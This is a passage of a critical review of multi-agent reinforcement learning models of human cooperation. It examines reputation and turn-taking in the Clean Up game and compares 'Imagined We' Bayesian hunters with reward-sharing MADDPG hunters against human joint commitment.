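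The two versions of the study differ on whether the model predicted turn-taking. McKee and colleagues call it a novel prediction, which they then tested on the human data. The 2025 version describes it as a pattern in the human data that the model also captures. Matching a known pattern can support a model, but less than a successful prediction can, because researchers may have chosen the model or the measure with the pattern in mind.

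The reputation term may also encourage turn-taking indirectly. Cleaning raises an agent's running total above the group's average, and the total then fades while others clean. The agent that cleaned least recently therefore tends to face the largest penalty and have the strongest incentive to clean next. Hughes and colleagues instead suggest that turn-taking is easier to learn than territories. When a cleaner leaves the river, a player in the orchard who sees it go soon finds fewer apples, which is a reliable cue to go and clean. Territories are harder to discover because five players exploring at random are very unlikely to stay in five separate areas. Training agents on a reputation term that counts cleaning over the whole round, without fading, would help separate the two explanations.

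It is also unclear how much people took turns at all. The score depends on the order in which players enter the river. Each entry earns 0 if the same player also made the previous entry, 0.25 if one other entry came in between, and so on up to 1 for four or more. The score for the round is the average. If five equally active players entered in a completely random order, the expected score would be

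0.2 × 0 + 0.16 × 0.25 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.75 + 0.4096 × 1 = 0.59

People scored 0.58 and 0.62, close to this value, while the identifiable agents scored 0.75, well above it. The score also rises when members share the cleaning more equally, even if they don't rotate. People may therefore have started to share the work more widely without rotating much. Researchers could check this by shuffling the order of entries within each round and recalculating the score.

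### Is reputation the reason?

Participants' reports fit the reputation account. After the experiment, 94 per cent said they had paid attention to the bars showing everyone's cleaning. On a seven-point scale, their average concern about what others thought of their cleaning was 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

But besides exposing people's reputations, the coloured avatars and bars showed who had cleaned recently, which helps a group decide who should go next, and made it easier to fine a particular free-rider. Each player could issue four fines per round, and each fine took 4 points from the giver and 40 from the target. Hughes and colleagues don't claim that reputation is necessarily what drives human cooperation in the game.

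The researchers argue that inequity aversion and social value orientation can't explain the effect of anonymity, because those terms depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. But the reputation term doesn't depend on identities either, only on the agent's own cleaning and the group's average. Anonymity reduces the agents' cooperation because the researchers make that information noisy. If they made the information about other players' rewards noisy instead, inequity-averse agents might clean less too.

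Hughes and colleagues say that, by the end of training, the penalties are small compared with the game rewards and mainly help agents discover cleaning. But under the printed formula, an agent just 1 below the average loses about 2.7 points per step, while the identifiable agents earned about 0.12 points per step from the game. Agents that take turns can't all stay that close to the average, so the code may scale the penalties down. If it doesn't, reputation dominates the agents' reward.

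People and agents also adapted over very different periods. The same participants played in both conditions within one session, and their groups showed no significant improvement between the first and last rounds of a condition. Each agent trained for 100 million steps in a single condition. Its training can't represent what people learned during the experiment, though it might loosely represent the experience they brought with them. The model also assumes everyone knows that cleaning earns a good reputation, which Hughes and colleagues list as a limitation.

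### Joint commitment

Agents in Clean Up have separate rewards. In *Imagined We*, Zhao (2023) criticises the more common practice of giving all agents the same reward, because a shared reward removes any reason to leave the team. People have interests of their own, such as saving effort, yet they often finish a joint task.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert explains this by joint commitment, in which people commit to a goal "as a body". No member can then withdraw alone, and each can demand that the others carry on. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality* entry adds that a joint commitment entitles partners to rebuke each other for not doing their part or for dividing the spoils unfairly. Aligned rewards create no such rights, and an agent that maximises reward should leave as soon as it can get more reward elsewhere.

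The psychologist Michael Tomasello regards shared intentions of this kind as distinctively human. *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) summarises the evidence from experiments with children and chimpanzees. Toddlers of 18 months tried to bring back an adult who had stopped taking part. Three-year-olds who received their own reward early kept working until their partner had one too. Chimpanzees didn't try to bring a partner back, and stopped helping once they had their own reward.

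In another experiment, pairs of chimpanzees could choose between raisins close by and bananas that they could get only by working together. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* reports that one chimpanzee usually set off for the bananas and the other followed. They did worse when a barrier made it hard to see each other, but they never called or gestured before giving up the raisins. Children in the same situation often did.

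This interpretation is controversial. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* objects that Tomasello's theory dismisses chimpanzees' calls during group hunts as excitement.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains shared intention through the intentions of individuals, without treating the group itself as an agent. In his account, each person intends that "we" do something together, their plans fit together, and everyone knows this. For example, two people share an intention to lift a crate if each intends that they lift it together, each plans to take one end, and both know this. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) applies Bratman's theory to group hunting and argues that individual intentions can create a hunting team without the sophisticated thinking that human institutions may require.

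### Three hunters and an imagined "We"

Tang and colleagues tested whether joint commitment helps explain how people hunt together. Three players each steered a dot on a screen and chased one, two or four computer-controlled dots. The prey were faster than the hunters, so one hunter could rarely catch anything alone. The team earned a point each time any player touched a prey. Eleven groups of three students played 20 trials with each number of prey, without talking.

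The researchers compared people with two kinds of artificial hunter. They trained the reward-sharing hunters with MADDPG, a 2017 algorithm that uses a central critic. The three hunters on each team received the same reward, and the researchers trained a separate team for each number of prey.

An "Imagined We" hunter treats the group as if it were a single agent, "We", and infers which prey that agent is chasing. At every time step, it does the following:

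1. It picks a prey at random, according to its current probabilities for the group's goal.
2. It works out how all three hunters should move to catch that prey, and carries out its own part.
3. It observes how all three actually moved, and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The update is

P(prey | moves) ∝ P(moves | prey) × P(prey)

Suppose there is one prey on the left and one on the right, and both are equally likely to be the group's goal at first. Suppose also that a hunter moves towards the goal 80 per cent of the time. Two hunters now move left and one moves right.

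| | Left prey | Right prey |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of these three moves | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Product | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| New probability | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The hunter that moved right makes the same update, so it will probably switch to the left prey. The chance that all three pick the same prey rises from 25 to 52 per cent. If all three then move left, the probability of the left prey rises to 0.996 and the chance of agreement to 99 per cent. A small majority can therefore turn into a stable joint goal without communication.

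The second step of this procedure uses a policy trained by MADDPG with a single prey. Both kinds of hunter therefore learn their movements by multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the two models are identical when there is one prey. When there are several, the "Imagined We" hunters infer a joint goal and chase it as if it were the only prey, while the reward-sharing hunters have to learn the whole task from reward.

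### What happened with more prey

| Measure | People | "Imagined We" | Reward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward as prey increased | Highest with four prey | No significant change | Fell from one to two and from two to four |
| Share of touches that lasted at least three time steps | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| Spread of touches over two prey | Middle | Smallest | Largest |
| Spread of touches over four prey | Larger | Larger | Smallest |

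Long touches suggest that the hunters had cornered the prey instead of brushing past it. Neither people nor models had instructions to produce them.

The spread is the entropy of the touches across prey. In bits, it is 0 when all touches are on one prey and 2 when they are divided equally among four. In an example trial from the data published with the later 2025 study, the hunters touched the four prey 118, 3, 5 and 2 times, an entropy of about 0.5 bits.

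Tang and colleagues conclude that the reward-sharing hunters were much less consistent in their goals. Their results with two prey support this, but the reported results with four prey contradict it, because the reward-sharing hunters had the lowest entropy there. Either the text reverses the comparison, or these hunters concentrated on fewer prey and still did badly.

The follow-up, *Joint commitment in human cooperative hunting through an “Imagined We”* (2025), also varied the prey's speed. People and "Imagined We" hunters kept performing well whatever the number or speed of the prey, but reward-sharing hunters did not. In a second experiment, observers rated each hunter's contribution to the catch. They gave high ratings to every member of the human and "Imagined We" teams, including those far from the prey, which suggests that distant hunters were doing something useful, such as closing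 off an escape route.

The "Imagined We" model is much closer to people than its rival, but not a full match. In the 2022 study, people's reward rose when there were four prey, but the model's didn't. Tang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes left two hunters with a trapped prey and sent the third after another, whereas the model always treats all three hunters as one group. *Theory of Minds* (2019) allows for more than one team arrangement. It compares a Bayesian model with people's judgements about scenes in which three hunters face two stags and two hares, and any two hunters can catch a stag together.

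### Does the failure extend to MARL in general?

The 2025 study concludes that people achieve cooperation through joint commitment "rather than simply motivating members through reward sharing". In its experiments, one way of training agents on a shared reward clearly did badly when there were several prey, but that doesn't mean reinforcement learning can't produce human-like hunting.

The comparison gives the "Imagined We" hunters several advantages. Their designers build in the assumption that the group has a single goal, which the reward-sharing hunters would have to learn. They also need only the simpler one-prey policy. Their probabilities carry over from one moment to the next, which gives them a memory of which prey the group has been chasing. As Tang and colleagues describe them, the reward-sharing hunters act on the current state. A recurrent network could learn to track the group's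 goal, as agents with memory can learn to infer what kind of player they face.

As a simple control, researchers could give three hunters with the one-prey policy a common signal indicating a randomly chosen prey. If these hunters did as well as the "Imagined We" hunters, the difficulty would be in choosing the same target, and Bayesian inference would be only one way to solve it. Researchers could also train newer algorithms for longer on the four-prey task, since MADDPG was several years old in 2022 and a comparison with a single algorithm can't separate its weaknesses from those of shared rewards.

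Shared rewards have a known weakness, the lazy agent problem. Tang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues of how sharing rewards affects coordinated hunting, in which MADDPG maximised the group's reward when there was one prey but had difficulty with free-riders. This is a reason to doubt shared reward as a model of human motivation, but many MARL agents, including those in Clean Up, receive individual rewards.

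### Does the hunt show joint commitment?

The "Imagined We" model would leave out much of what Gilbert means by joint commitment even if it described people's hunting perfectly. Its hunters converge on a goal and tend to stay with it, but they change goals when the evidence changes, without the others releasing them, and they have no way to object when a partner leaves the chase. Each hunter also keeps its own version of "We", which is compatible with Bratman's view that shared intentions belong to individuals.

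All hunters in the game share every point, so none can gain at the others' expense, and the game doesn't test whether people resist temptation. *Commitment* argues that commitments stabilised early human hunting by protecting it against short-term incentives to cheat. To test this, researchers could interrupt a hunt halfway through and offer one hunter a private bonus for chasing different prey. If people stayed, or if their partners protested when they left, that would be evidence of commitment. *The Sense of Commitment* (Michael, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) proposes a framework for studying what makes people feel committed without an explicit promise.

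Simpler mechanisms might also account for the hunting behaviour. A hunter could follow whoever moves first, as the chimpanzees did with the bananas, or join whichever prey has the most pursuers. It could also infer each partner's goal separately, without imagining a group agent. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) found in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* that planning agents that infer others' intentions outperformed agents that don't, with both human and artificial partners. Tang and colleagues compared the "Imagined We" with only one alternative, so they can't tell whether the imagined group is necessary.

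Hunting is an especially uncertain guide to how a hunter thinks. Researchers often took hunts in which animals play different roles as a sign of large brains and aspects of theory of mind, but *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* notes that smaller-brained animals such as birds also hunt this way. A task can lead to similar behaviour in very different systems, as it did with the mice and the agents that poked in time with each other.

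### Mixed teams

Tang and colleagues first tested how well the models fit in with people by replacing one person in a recorded hunt with an artificial hunter. The "Imagined We" hunter preserved the team's distribution of touches much better than the reward-sharing hunter did. But the other two people and the prey moved exactly as they had in the recording, so they couldn't respond to the new hunter. The test shows that the model can follow a goal that people have already chosen, which is easier than choosing one with them.

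In the 2025 study *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”*, people and models hunted together live. According to the laboratory's summary, teams that combined people with "Imagined We" hunters matched all-human teams in performance and in how people experienced the teamwork. Replacing more people with reward-sharing hunters made both worse. In one demonstration, a reward-sharing hunter kept chasing a different prey from its two human partners. One of the people eventually gave up on the joint chase, and all three ended up pursuing different prey.

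These live games are better evidence than the replays, because people and the agent could adapt to each other. But they don't show that the "Imagined We" hunters think as people do, since a partner with a quite different mechanism could work just as well if people could easily recognise its goals and it joined in pursuing theirs.

Tang and colleagues cite a study of Hanabi in which people rated a reinforcement learning partner lower than other artificial partners for teamwork, interpretability and trust, although the teams scored the same. In the Clean Up experiments, people played only with people and agents only with agents, so we can't infer from the close match between the two kinds of group whether a trained agent would take its turn cleaning the river with four human players, or whether they would trust it to.
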